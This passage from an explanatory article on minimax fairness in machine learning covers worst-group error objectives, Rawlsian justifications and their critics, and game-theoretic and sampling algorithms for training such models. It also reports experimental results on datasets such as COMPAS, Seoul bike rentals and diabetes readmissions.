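# Minimax fairness in machine learning: training models for the worst-off group

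## What minimax fairness asks for

Under minimax fairness, the best machine-learning model is the one with the lowest error on whichever group of people it serves worst. Most training procedures instead aim for a low average error over everybody, and much of the research on algorithmic fairness has aimed for equal error rates across groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed the minimax standard for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) then gave training algorithms for it, with proofs that they converge.

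A speech recognition system can be very accurate overall and still make many mistakes with minority accents. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the averaging itself. A small group contributes little to the average that training minimises, so lowering that group's error barely changes the average.

### The objective

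A model h takes in a description x of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction. A loss function L scores the prediction against the true outcome y. For yes-or-no predictions the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a predicted quantity it is often the squared difference. The group risk of h on group k is its average loss over the nₖ members of that group:

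Rₖ(h) = (1/nₖ) × the sum of L(h(x), y) over the members of group k

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is simply the group's error rate.

Training chooses from a fixed set of candidates, the model class H, which might contain all linear models or all decision trees of depth 8. Every claim about a "lowest possible" error is relative to that set. Ordinary training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the member of H with the lowest average loss over all the training data. Each person counts once in that average, so if the groups do not overlap it equals the group risks weighted by the groups' shares of the data. The minimax objective drops the weights and keeps only the largest term:

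choose h in H to minimise the maximum over k of Rₖ(h)

That maximum is the worst-group error of h, and a model in H that minimises it is a minimax model. The expression doesn't include group sizes, so a group of two hundred people in a data set of a million constrains the choice of model as firmly as the majority does. Such a small group also makes the choice less reliable, because an error rate measured on two hundred people is only a rough estimate of the group's error on new data. In the bound that Diana and colleagues prove, the possible gap between the worst-group error in training and on new data depends mainly on the sample size of the smallest group.

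Diana and colleagues also allow randomised models. A randomised model is a probability distribution over H, and each prediction uses a model freshly drawn from it. Its risk on a group is the expected risk over the draws. Randomising can lower the worst-group error below what any single model in H achieves.

### Two models and a mixture

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of the data and group 2 makes up 20%, and training has only two models to choose from.

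| Choice | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Model 1 with probability 0.4, model 2 with probability 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, whose average error is about half that of model 2. If randomising is not allowed, the minimax rule selects model 2, because its higher group error is 0.35, compared with 0.40 for model 1. The mixture has a lower worst-group error than either model. If p is the probability of drawing model 1, the expected error is 0.35 − 0.25p on group 1 and 0.15 + 0.25p on group 2. Raising p reduces the error on group 1 but increases it on group 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.25. Finding the best mixture in a large class of models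 requires an algorithm, and Diana and colleagues use one that treats the search as a game between a learner and a regulator.

The mixture makes considerably more mistakes overall. Among 1,000 people, model 1 makes 80 mistakes in each group, 160 in all. The mixture makes 250, with 30 fewer in group 2 but 120 more in group 1. Anyone who adopts the minimax rule has to be willing to defend that trade-off on the ground that group 2 started with an error rate four times as high. Randomising is also awkward because two people with identical records may get different answers depending on the draw. The error rate of 0.25 is an expectation over such draws.

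A model is Pareto efficient, a term from economics, if no other model in the class is at least as good for every group and better for one. Such models form the Pareto front. If mixtures count as members of the class, every row of the table is on the front, as is every other mixture of the two models, because any change that helps one group hurts the other. Martinez and colleagues describe models on the front as doing no unnecessary harm. Ordinary training gives a model at one end of this front, and the minimax rule gives one in the middle. Other measures, such as each group's regret (its risk compared with the best the class could do for that group alone), can lead to different points, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) illustrates.

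### Why not equal errors?

The mixture in the table gives both groups the same error, so in this example the minimax rule also satisfies equal-error fairness, which requires all groups to have the same error rate. With other numbers it may not, because the minimax rule allows gaps between groups' error rates. A short argument shows the benefit of allowing them.

No group has a higher error under a minimax model than under a model from the same class that gives every group the same error. If that shared error is c, the equal-error model's worst-group error is also c. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error in the class, V, so V ≤ c, and no group's error under it exceeds V. This holds for any data, loss or number of groups, but the minimax model must be exact. A solution whose worst-group error is 0.01 above the minimum can leave some group worse off by as much as 0.01.

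The argument allows equality, but the inequality is strict when one group is harder to predict than another for reasons no model can remove. Suppose the outcomes in group 2 depend partly on chance events that no record contains, so that no model can bring its error below 0.30, and suppose the class contains a model with errors of 0.10 on group 1 and 0.30 on group 2. An equal-error model must then have an error of at least 0.30 on group 1 too. A developer who can see group membership could equalize the errors by reversing a random quarter of the yes-or-no predictions for group 1, since 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, but this would not help group 2. Martinez and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which the two groups' data contain different amounts of noise. Along the Pareto front, one group can do better only if the other does worse. Beyond the end of the front, the gap between the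 groups keeps closing, but only because the better-served group does worse.

The example also shows that the minimax objective alone does not rule out the sabotaged model. With an error of 0.30 for both groups, that model has the same worst-group error as the original, so it too is a minimax model by the bare definition. Martinez and colleagues exclude it by allowing only models on the Pareto front. Diana and colleagues also exclude it here, because they break ties by choosing the model with the lowest average error.

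With three or more groups, even the softer aim of narrowing the gap can conflict with the minimax rule. For example, one model might have group errors of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.29, and another 0.25, 0.32 and 0.26. The second model narrows the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 0.20 to 0.07, but raises the worst error from 0.30 to 0.32. Neither model dominates the other, because the third group has a lower error under the second model. Martinez and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason to minimise the largest risk directly.

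The harm of raising one group's error for the sake of equality depends on who is in that group. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where most of the families are disadvantaged whatever their race or income bracket. Making predictions worse for some of these families would not redistribute anything. A defender of equal errors could answer that the requirement pushes developers to find better data about group 2, because errors stay high for everyone until they do. The dominance argument doesn't address this claim about incentives, because it holds the class of models fixed. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision to policymakers. They add that a policymaker who insists on equality should still start from the minimax model and then degrade it until the errors are equal, since the result is no worse for any group than an equal-error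 model trained directly.

### The debt to Rawls

Researchers in this field often appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls. Hashimoto and colleagues call their work a direct application of Rawls's theory of distributive justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource being distributed. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) calls the model with the lowest maximum error rate the "Rawls classifier".

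The idea comes from the difference principle in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which applies to social and economic inequalities once equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place. Under this principle, the well-off may justly have better prospects only if those prospects are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. Rawls gives the example of a society in which people born into the entrepreneurial class can expect more from life than people born into the class of unskilled labourers. This inequality is permissible only if reducing it would leave the labourers even worse off, for instance because the entrepreneurs' rewards encourage innovation that eventually benefits everyone.

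Like Rawls's principle, minimax fairness tolerates inequality and judges by the position of the worst-off. The match is less exact than the borrowed name suggests, even in theory. In the noisy example above, group 1's low error does nothing for group 2, so it hardly seems to "improve" group 2's prospects in the principle's sense. Rawls adopts a refinement for such ties that does favour errors of 0.10 and 0.30 over 0.30 and 0.30. It compares the worst-off first and, if they fare equally well, the second-worst-off, and so on up. Restricting the choice to the Pareto front has a similar effect in the machine-learning version.

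The larger differences concern what Rawls was writing about. For Rawls, the primary subject of justice is the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, and how these shape what people can expect over their whole lives. The principle compares representative holders of social positions by their shares of rights, opportunities, income and wealth. A bank's credit model looks much more like deciding how to allot goods to needy people one knows than like setting up a constitution. Rawls explicitly sets such allotment cases aside and warns that intuitions about them may be a poor guide to designing a society.

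Some philosophers think Rawls's principle can apply beyond its original setting. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) accepts this, but an example it takes from the philosopher Buijsman shows how much work this takes. In lending, simulations suggest that by far the costliest mistake for a disadvantaged group is a loan that the borrower turns out to be unable to repay. An error rate counts that mistake and a wrongly refused loan equally, whereas a Rawlsian would want to know how each affects the finances of the worst-off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) makes a related criticism of an earlier attempt to turn the difference principle into a statistical measure: it compares groups' errors with one another, when the principle concerns absolute welfare, and it does not identify the people who are worst off in society. The minimax objective avoids the first problem, since it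 depends on the level of the worst error rather than the gap between groups. It still has the second, because the group with the highest error rate may be a prosperous one whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Rawls supplies a pattern of reasoning, but a developer who applies it to error rates still has to argue that errors are a reasonable measure of harm in their particular case.

### When one group decides everything

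The main objection to the minimax rule, which predates its use in machine learning, is that it gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they stand to gain and however much others lose. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a doctor who has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi reads the difference principle as giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

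Rawls replied, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), that the criterion was never meant for small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" and restated the case at national scale, as a choice about which of several hundred thousand patients should have priority for scarce medical care. Minimax fairness has a problem whichever of them is right. If Rawls is right about scale, the objection doesn't apply to his theory of justice, but the theory doesn't support using the criterion for most classifiers either. If Harsanyi is right, the objection applies to the theory as well as to minimax fairness.

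Suppose again that groups 1 and 2 make up 80% and 20% of the population. One model has error rates of 0.10 on group 1 and 0.31 on group 2, and another has 0.29 and 0.30. The minimax rule requires the second model, even though group 1's error nearly triples, group 2's falls by only one percentage point, and the average error rises from 0.142 to 0.292. Mixing the models does not help, because group 2 has the higher error under both and any weight on the first model raises it. The choice would be the same if group 2 were a thousandth of the population. A single group that is hard to predict can determine which model is chosen, as long as its error can still be reduced slightly.

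The usual reply is to relax the bound. Diana and colleagues let the developer set a ceiling γ, no lower than the best achievable worst-group error, and then solve a different problem:

minimise the average loss of h, subject to Rₖ(h) ≤ γ for every group k

Setting γ to 0.31 makes the model with errors of 0.10 and 0.31 acceptable again, which removes the absurdity. In the table's example, γ = 0.25 gives the minimax mixture. Raising the ceiling to 0.30 allows model 1 a probability of 0.6, so the errors become 0.20 and 0.30 and the average falls from 0.25 to 0.22. At γ = 0.40, the result is the model that ordinary training would have chosen.

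This is a good practical answer, but it gives up some of the minimax principle. Philosophers call a rule sufficientarian if it requires every group to reach an acceptable level but gives no special priority below or above that level. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists sufficientarianism and maximin as separate theories of fair distribution, along with prioritarianism, which adds up the groups' utilities but multiplies that of the worst-off group by some k greater than 1. If utility is just the negative of the error rate, a prioritarian would accept the one-point gain for group 2 in the example above only if k were greater than 19. The data don't determine k or γ. But Diana and colleagues can trace the whole curve of average error against worst-group error by solving the problem for many values of γ, so whoever sets the ceiling can see how much average error rises for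 each point of reduction in worst-group error.

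## Bike rentals and recidivism: a game between a learner and a regulator

A line of algebra was enough to find the minimax mixture of two models. A class such as all linear models has infinitely many members, so nobody can list their group errors in a table and solve for the best mixture directly. Diana and colleagues instead use a training procedure that accepts a weight for each data point, which most developers already have. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, runs this procedure many times, changes the weights between runs, and keeps every resulting model.

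### The algorithm

MinimaxFair sets up a game between a learner and a regulator, both of which are parts of the same program. The learner chooses models and tries to keep a weighted error low. The regulator decides how much each group counts in that error and tries to make it high. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. It runs for T rounds:

1. Before the first round, the regulator sets the weight λₖ of each group k to the group's share of the data.
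2. In round t, the learner finds the model hₜ in H with the lowest weighted error, which is the sum over k of λₖ × Rₖ(hₜ).
3. The regulator multiplies each weight λₖ by exp(η × Rₖ(hₜ)), where η is a small positive number called the step size. Then the next round begins.
4. After T rounds, the output is a randomised model that draws one of h₁, …, h_T with equal probability.

If the groups do not overlap, the first round is ordinary training. After that, the groups with the highest errors gain weight fastest. All the weights grow, but only their ratios affect the learner's choice. The learner gives each member of group k a weight of λₖ/nₖ, and a person who belongs to several groups gets the sum of those weights, so the algorithm can protect overlapping groups, such as women and an ethnic minority, at the same time.

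The second step takes the most computation. The proofs assume a weighted-training oracle, a procedure that takes any set of weights and returns the model in the class with exactly the lowest weighted loss. Linear regression with squared error has such a procedure because its loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. There is no efficient procedure for minimising the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. The assumption therefore sets aside the difficulty of ordinary training, so that the proofs cover only the work the minimax objective adds.

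A developer could also train a separate model for each group, which makes every group's error as low as the model class allows. But that requires groups that do not overlap and knowing each person's group at prediction time. Diana and colleagues point out that using a protected attribute this way can be illegal in credit and insurance. MinimaxFair needs group membership only during training, although they included it among the features in their own experiments.

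### Ten rounds of the two-model example

In the earlier example, model 1 has errors of 0.10 and 0.40 on the two groups, and model 2 has errors of 0.35 and 0.15. The groups make up 80% and 20% of the data. The table shows the game with a step size of 1 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Round | Weight on group 1 | Weight on group 2 | Learner's choice | Model 1's share of rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
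| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | Model 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.252 | Model 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.313 | Model 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.381 | Model 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.454 | Model 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.472 | 0.528 | Model 2 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.478 | Model 1 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.447 | 0.553 | Model 2 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.497 | 0.503 | Model 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.546 | 0.454 | Model 1 | 70% |

The learner prefers model 1 exactly when group 1 has more weight than group 2. Each round with model 1 multiplies the ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's by exp(0.40 − 0.10), or about 1.35. After five such rounds the ratio has risen from 0.25 to 1.12, so the learner switches to model 2. Each round with model 2 multiplies the ratio by exp(0.15 − 0.35), or about 0.82, which soon brings it back below 1, and the learner returns to model 1.

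From round 6 on, the learner's choices repeat in a cycle of five: model 2, model 1, model 2, model 2, model 1. In each cycle, the two rounds with model 1 raise the logarithm of the ratio by a total of 0.6, and the three rounds with model 2 lower it by the same amount. In the long run, the learner chooses model 1 in 40% of the rounds and model 2 in 60%, which are the proportions of the minimax mixture. Because the game opens with a run of model 1, the mixture takes a while to approach these proportions. Its worst-group error is 0.325 after 10 rounds and 0.26 after 75, against a minimum of 0.25.

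The game never settles on one model. A developer who kept only the last round's model would have a worst-group error of 0.40 or 0.35, depending on when the program stopped. The solution is the average over the rounds, so MinimaxFair keeps all the models.

### Why the average is nearly optimal

The proof depends on the regulator's regret. After T rounds, this is the highest total error the regulator could have obtained by putting all the weight on one group for the whole game, minus the total weighted error it actually obtained. This is the usual meaning of regret in repeated games and is unrelated to a group's regret. The exponential rule in step 3 keeps the regulator's regret low on any sequence of models, even one chosen by an opponent.

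Let A be the weighted error averaged over all rounds, where the regulator's weights in each round add up to 1. If the regulator's regret per round is at most ε, then no group's average error over the rounds exceeds A + ε. That average equals the group's expected error under the final randomised model, so the model's worst-group error is also at most A + ε.

The other half of the argument depends on the learner, which picks the model with the lowest weighted error in every round. Its weighted error is therefore no higher than a minimax model's would be under the same weights. A weighted average of a minimax model's group errors can't exceed the largest of them, which is V, the lowest achievable worst-group error, so A ≤ V. Combined with the first half, this means the final model's worst-group error is at most V + ε. Game theorists call the result an approximate equilibrium, because neither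 player could gain more than ε by switching to another fixed strategy.

The remaining question is how many rounds it takes to bring the regret down. For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, the bound in Diana and colleagues is

T = ln K / (2ε²)

With four groups and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 6,900 rounds. Going from four groups to eight raises the total by only half, but doubling the precision by halving ε quadruples it. Each round is a complete training run, so running this many is easy for a small linear regression but infeasible for a large neural network.

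The proof gives the step size as 8 ln K / T, but the standard result uses the square root of that quantity, which here is 4ε, or 0.04. The standard result also starts with equal weights on all the groups, whereas MinimaxFair starts by weighting each group by its share of the data. A group that starts with very little weight takes longer to influence the model, so ln K has to be replaced by the logarithm of 1 over the smallest group's share. If that group is a thousandth of the data, the guarantee takes about five times as many rounds as it does for four groups that start equal. MinimaxFair still converges despite these two problems. The bound is also a worst case, and the two-model example came within 0.01 of the optimum after 75 rounds, while the formula for two equally weighted groups gives about 3,500.

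### Keeping every group under a ceiling

MinimaxFair pays no attention to average error after the first round. The relaxed problem, in which a developer sets a ceiling γ on every group's error and minimises the average error below it, needs a different regulator. In the second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, each group has a penalty λₖ that starts at zero. The learner minimises the sum of (pₖ + λₖ) × Rₖ(h), where pₖ is the group's share of the data. The regulator then changes each penalty to

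max(λₖ + η × (Rₖ(hₜ) − γ), 0)

A group's penalty rises when its error is over the ceiling, in proportion to the excess, and falls when its error is under the ceiling, though never below zero. A group that stays well under the ceiling therefore has no influence beyond its share of the population. The output is again a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

In the two-model example with a ceiling of 0.30 and a step size of 1, group 2's penalty rises by 0.10 in each round that uses model 1 and falls by 0.15 in each round that uses model 2. The learner switches models when the penalty passes about 0.6. To keep the penalty near that level, the learner must use model 1 in three of every five rounds, which matches the probability of 0.6 found earlier by algebra.

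The guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker. Diana and colleagues prove that the average error comes within ε of the best possible and that no group exceeds the ceiling by more than ε, after

T = (1 / (4ε²)) × (1/ε² + 2K)²

rounds. For four groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 250 billion. The number is so large partly because the regulator must be able to threaten penalties as high as 1/ε. At that level, breaking the ceiling by ε costs the learner at least 1, which is as much as it could ever save in average error. Nobody would run the algorithm for that long, so the theorem establishes that the method converges and says little about how long it takes in practice.

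False-positive rates show why the relaxed version is necessary. A false positive is a "yes" prediction when the truth is "no", such as a defendant who is predicted to reoffend but does not. A developer may care about false positives more than other errors because they can contribute to wrongful detention. But the pure minimax problem for false positives has a useless solution, which is to predict "no" for everybody and so give every group a false-positive rate of zero. With a ceiling, the same adjustment of penalties applies only to the cases in each group where the truth is "no", and minimizing the average error discourages the model from predicting "no" for everybody.

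Diana and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. The model predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. When the average error was lowest, the worst group's false-positive rate was about 0.37. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an average error of 0.39, and lowering the cap to zero raised the error by about five more percentage points, to 0.44.

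### Crime rates, bicycles and arrests

Linear regression is the only setting in the experiments where the oracle exists. The first test used 1,594 US communities and 133 features from the census, a police survey and FBI crime records. The model predicted violent crimes per head, and each group consisted of the communities where a particular race was the most numerous. At the start, communities with a black plurality had the highest mean squared error and those with a white plurality had the lowest, at 0.005. Over the rounds, the regulator moved weight from the white-plurality communities to the black-plurality ones. The final worst-group error was slightly under 0.02, with three groups almost level and the white-plurality communities a little below them.

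Both the preprint and the published version give the starting error for the black-plurality communities as 0.3 in the text, which is almost certainly a misprint. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* page states that all the numeric data lie between 0 and 1, so a model that guessed 0.5 for every community would have a squared error of at most 0.25. A second check doesn't depend on the scale. Ordinary training has the lowest average error in the class, so its average can't exceed that of the minimax model, which is under 0.02. A group with an error of 0.3 would by itself push the average above 0.02 unless it contained fewer than one in 15 communities. The intended figure may have been 0.03, in which case the minimax model cut the worst error by about a third, a respectable result but far less than the fifteenfold reduction the printed numbers imply.

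The near-tie among the worst-off groups is typical. If a single group had the highest error and another model had lower error on that group, mixing in a little of that model would lower the maximum. The regulator's adjustments therefore tend to stop only when two or more groups are tied for the highest error, or when the worst-off group's error is already as low as the model class permits.

The second regression test compares the minimax rule with equal-error fairness on 8,760 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. The equal-error algorithm, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, enforces equality with weights that can turn negative. When a weight is negative, a larger error on that data point lowers the training loss, and squared error has no upper limit, so the training problem stops being convex. Seasonal differences in forecast error raise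 no question of justice, but the bicycle data suit the comparison because the weights happened to stay positive. The two solutions differed only in that equal-error fairness raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the other two seasons, whose errors did not fall. This matches the theory's dominance argument almost exactly.

The COMPAS comparison looks more dramatic. It covers 4,904 people, and the algorithms had to protect groups defined by race and groups defined by sex at once. Under the minimax model, the worst group's error was about 0.325 and the lowest was 0.295. Under the equal-error model, every group's error was between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the group that did worst under the minimax model had an error five or six percentage points higher.

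Equalizing the errors doesn't by itself require so large a loss, since making the minimax model worse for the better-served groups would have left all the errors close to 0.325. Diana and colleagues say the only equal-error model the program could find did worse for everybody. That result depends on the classifiers available and how the program searched among them. Both sides of the comparison used a paired regression classifier, which fits one linear regression to the cost of answering "yes" and another to the cost of answering "no", then gives the answer with the lower predicted cost. It can handle negative weights, but it isn't guaranteed to find the classifier with the fewest errors.

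In one of the preprint's experiments, models predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would take up a term deposit, with customers divided into 12 groups based on occupation. The minimax model had a worst-group error of 0.22 when the learner used logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. The equal-error algorithm, which had to use paired regression, gave every group an error of about 0.29. The minimax learner also gave every group an error of about 0.29 when it used paired regression, so the whole difference came from the classifier. The minimax rule does have the advantage that it never needs negative weights, which lets the developer use the better method. Even so, the COMPAS gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by requiring equal errors.

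In classification, nobody can minimise the error rate efficiently, so logistic regression minimises log-loss, a convex loss that penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the true answer. The guarantees of MinimaxFair apply to log-loss as long as the losses are bounded, but they do not carry over to the error rate. On the bank data, the trade-off curves for log-loss and error rate had similar shapes. On records of 395 Portuguese students, the log-loss curve was smooth, but the error rates moved erratically, and the average and worst-group error often fell together. That can't happen along a true trade-off curve, so many of the models on the path were not the best available. Diana and colleagues therefore call their method a principled heuristic for classification.

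Most of these results are also in-sample, meaning the errors were measured on the training data. This is reasonable for checking whether an algorithm solves the problem it was given, but it doesn't show how well the protected groups would fare in use. The published version adds two tests with a quarter of the data held back. On the bicycle data, the training and held-back errors were nearly identical for all four seasons. On 50,790 records of internet connections, where the model detects attacks and the groups are network protocols, the worst-group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on the held-back data, and the protocol with the highest error was different in each case. Both data sets have large groups. There is no such test for COMPAS or the crime data, where small groups make one more important.

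### Drawing the next example from the worst-off group

A full training run in every round is wasteful because the weights change only slightly between rounds. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full run with a single small update. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the highest loss under the current model, draws one random data point from that group, and moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that point. It returns the average of the parameters from all steps.

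This is the same game as in MinimaxFair, where the learner always makes its best reply and the regulator adapts gradually, but with the roles reversed. The regulator now always puts all the weight on the worst-off group, which is its best reply, and the learner adapts gradually. The proof is nearly the same, with the roles swapped. Gradient descent, the method of small steps, guarantees that the learner's average loss on the points it saw is not much higher than a minimax model's would have been. Those points came from some mixture of the groups, and a minimax model's expected loss on any such mixture is at most V.

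The theorem covers losses that are convex in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. After T steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds the minimum by no more than

WL/√T + 2ρ

where W measures how far the parameters can be from their starting point, L is a bound on how steep the loss can be, and ρ is the largest likely gap between a group's loss on the sample used for checking and its true loss. The smallest group governs ρ. More steps shrink the first term only, so a developer with 50 people from some minority can't make up for the lack of data by running the program longer. The full theorem also assumes that each draw is a fresh one, independent of the checking sample. If the program redraws from a fixed data set, the guarantee covers the training error alone.

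Abernethy and colleagues also give an accelerated version, which keeps explicit group weights, as MinimaxFair does, and uses all the data at every step. After T steps, its excess training loss is at most 2WL√(ln K)/T. Cutting the excess by a factor of ten takes ten times as many steps, while the sampling version needs a hundred times as many. MinimaxFair also has the slower rate, and each of its steps is an entire training run.

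Convexity also means that averaging the models' parameters gives a single model whose loss is never higher than the average of their losses. This fixed model does at least as well as drawing a model at random from the whole sequence, and it gives two people with identical records the same answer. This shortcut isn't available for other kinds of model, for which finding a single model that matches the mixture can be computationally hard.

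Like Abernethy and colleagues' *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, by Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2021), builds up a training set by choosing which group to sample next. It proves that for a certain class of problems no algorithm can do better in general. Shekhar and colleagues assume that each group's best model has a lower loss on that group than on any other. Abernethy and colleagues object that this fails whenever the minimax model has a single worst-off group. The minimax model must then be the best one for that group, since otherwise mixing in a better one would lower the maximum loss, yet its loss is higher on that group than on any other. They report that the assumption did not hold in any of their experiments.

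### How the sampling method performed

Abernethy and colleagues tested their algorithms against MinimaxFair and the earlier algorithm of Martinez and colleagues on three classification problems. The first uses 1,885 survey responses to predict whether a person has taken cannabis in the past decade, with the United States, the United Kingdom and all other countries as groups. The second uses COMPAS again, but with groups by race only. The third uses 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes to predict readmission, with five age bands as groups. All the models in the table are logistic regressions. The results for the first two data sets are on training data, while the diabetes results are on the third of the records held out from training.

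| Data | Method | Worst-group log-loss | Worst-group error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis use | MinimaxFair | 0.5894 | 0.2964 |
| Cannabis use | Martinez and colleagues | 0.5889 | 0.2950 |
| Cannabis use | Sampling, with 20 people per group for checking | 0.5889 | 0.2960 |
| Cannabis use | Accelerated version | 0.5889 | 0.2960 |
| COMPAS | MinimaxFair | 0.6200 | 0.3292 |
| COMPAS | Martinez and colleagues | 0.6196 | 0.3370 |
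| COMPAS | Accelerated version | 0.6196 | 0.3370 |
| Diabetes | MinimaxFair | 0.6563 | 0.3652 |
| Diabetes | Martinez and colleagues | 0.6456 | 0.3650 |
| Diabetes | Sampling | 0.6455 | 0.3650 |

The methods agree closely, as they should if they all solve the same problem, but the sampling method is faster. To avoid comparing programming languages, Abernethy and colleagues counted how many times each algorithm read a data point. On the cannabis data, MinimaxFair needed around 10 million reads to converge, and the sampling method needed far fewer. Most of the sampling method's reads were spent finding the worst-off group, so checking only 20 people from each group made it faster still, with no visible loss of quality. Despite its better theoretical rate, the accelerated version was only about as fast as sampling with a full check of the data. Its settings came from rough estimates, though,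 and careful tuning might have helped.

On COMPAS, the accelerated version put all its weight on African-American defendants after a couple of hundred steps. Abernethy and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that MinimaxFair's weights seemed to be moving toward the same weighting over 10,000 rounds, but much more slowly. With all the weight on one group, the minimax model is the best model for that group, regardless of the rest of the data.

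The same experiment shows the weakness of log-loss as a stand-in for error rate. African-American defendants had the highest log-loss, but white defendants had the highest error rate, 0.3370 against 0.3309. The algorithm therefore focused on a group that was not the worst-off by the measure most people would look at. MinimaxFair came slightly less close to the optimal log-loss, but its error rate was lower for every group.

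A low error rate on COMPAS may have little value because the label records what the justice system did. Abernethy and colleagues warn that where policing is racially biased, arrests are a poor guide to who commits crimes. A model can then achieve a low worst-group error, or satisfy equal-error fairness, by reproducing that bias.

The diabetes results are the best evidence that these methods work on new data. The sampling method's worst-group error rate was 0.3618 in training and 0.3650 on the unseen records. MinimaxFair also generalised well, but only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. In the earlier draft, there was a very large gap between MinimaxFair's training and test results when it used the weaker setting that was enough for the sampling method. The stronger penalty may partly explain MinimaxFair's higher log-loss in the table.

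Abernethy and colleagues also applied the sampling idea to a small neural network on the diabetes data, where the theorem does not apply because the loss is not convex. They skipped the averaging and used the final model. The worst-off group still had a lower loss and a lower error rate than under ordinary training.

### Blending in the whole population

The sampling method has its own answer to the complaint that one hopeless group can dictate the result. Before each draw, the program tosses a biased coin. With probability p it samples from the whole population, and otherwise it samples from the worst-off group. This amounts to minimising a blended objective:

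(1 − p) × worst-group loss + p × average loss

Setting p to 0 gives the minimax rule, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training. In the earlier example of a hard-to-predict group, the minimax rule's choice lowers the worst error by 0.01 and raises the average by 0.15. Under the blended objective, that choice stops being worthwhile once 0.15p exceeds 0.01(1 − p), or when p is just above 0.06. A small weight on the general population is therefore enough to prevent trade-offs this lopsided.

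On the cannabis data, varying the blending probability p traced almost the same trade-off curve as varying the error ceiling γ in MinimaxFairRelaxed. A policymaker who sets a ceiling makes a commitment that people can check, such as that no group's error will exceed 30%. The blending probability is easier to implement and always has a solution, while no model can meet a ceiling below the lowest achievable worst-group error. But p only sets how much the worst-off group counts relative to the average, so nobody can tell from its value how high any group's error will be until the model has been trained.

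## Deaths in intensive care: choosing among efficient models

MinimaxFair outputs a random mixture of all the models it has trained. Martinez and colleagues instead look for a single fixed model. They treat each group's risk as a separate objective and search the Pareto front for the minimax model. The front usually contains infinitely many models, so the method uses group weights to move along it.

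### Why weighted sums reach the whole front

If each group has a positive weight μₖ, and the weights add up to 1, then a model that minimises the sum of μₖ × Rₖ(h) is always on the front, because a model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower sum. The converse, that every model on the front minimises some such sum, is false for some classes of models.

Suppose a class contains only three models, whose risks on two groups are (0.10, 0.40), (0.30, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.10). All three are efficient, and the second is the minimax model, but minimizing a weighted average of the group risks never selects it. Its weighted risk is 0.30 for any weights, while at least one of the other two always has a weighted risk of 0.25 or less.

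Convexity removes this problem. Here, a class of models is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members, meaning the model that averages their predicted probabilities for each case. If the loss is convex too, the averaged model's risk on each group is no higher than the average of the two models' risks on that group. Averaging the two outer models then gives risks of at most 0.25 on both groups, so the middle model is no longer efficient. When both the class and the loss are convex, the front has no dents, so through any point on it one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three groups) with every achievable combination of risks on or above it. The slope of that line gives the group weights for which the point is optimal. At the ends of the front, a group's weight may have to be zero.

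Log-loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, and Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks form a convex class, because a large enough network can approximate any function, including the average of two other networks. But a network of fixed size may be unable to represent that average, and even when a network can represent it, training may fail to find the right weights. Logistic regression isn't a convex class, because the average of two logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve.

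### The best compromise in closed form

With unlimited data and no restriction on the class, the model that minimises the weighted sum has an explicit formula:

h(x) = [sum over groups a of μₐ × p(x|a) × p(y|x,a)] / [sum over groups a of μₐ × p(x|a)]

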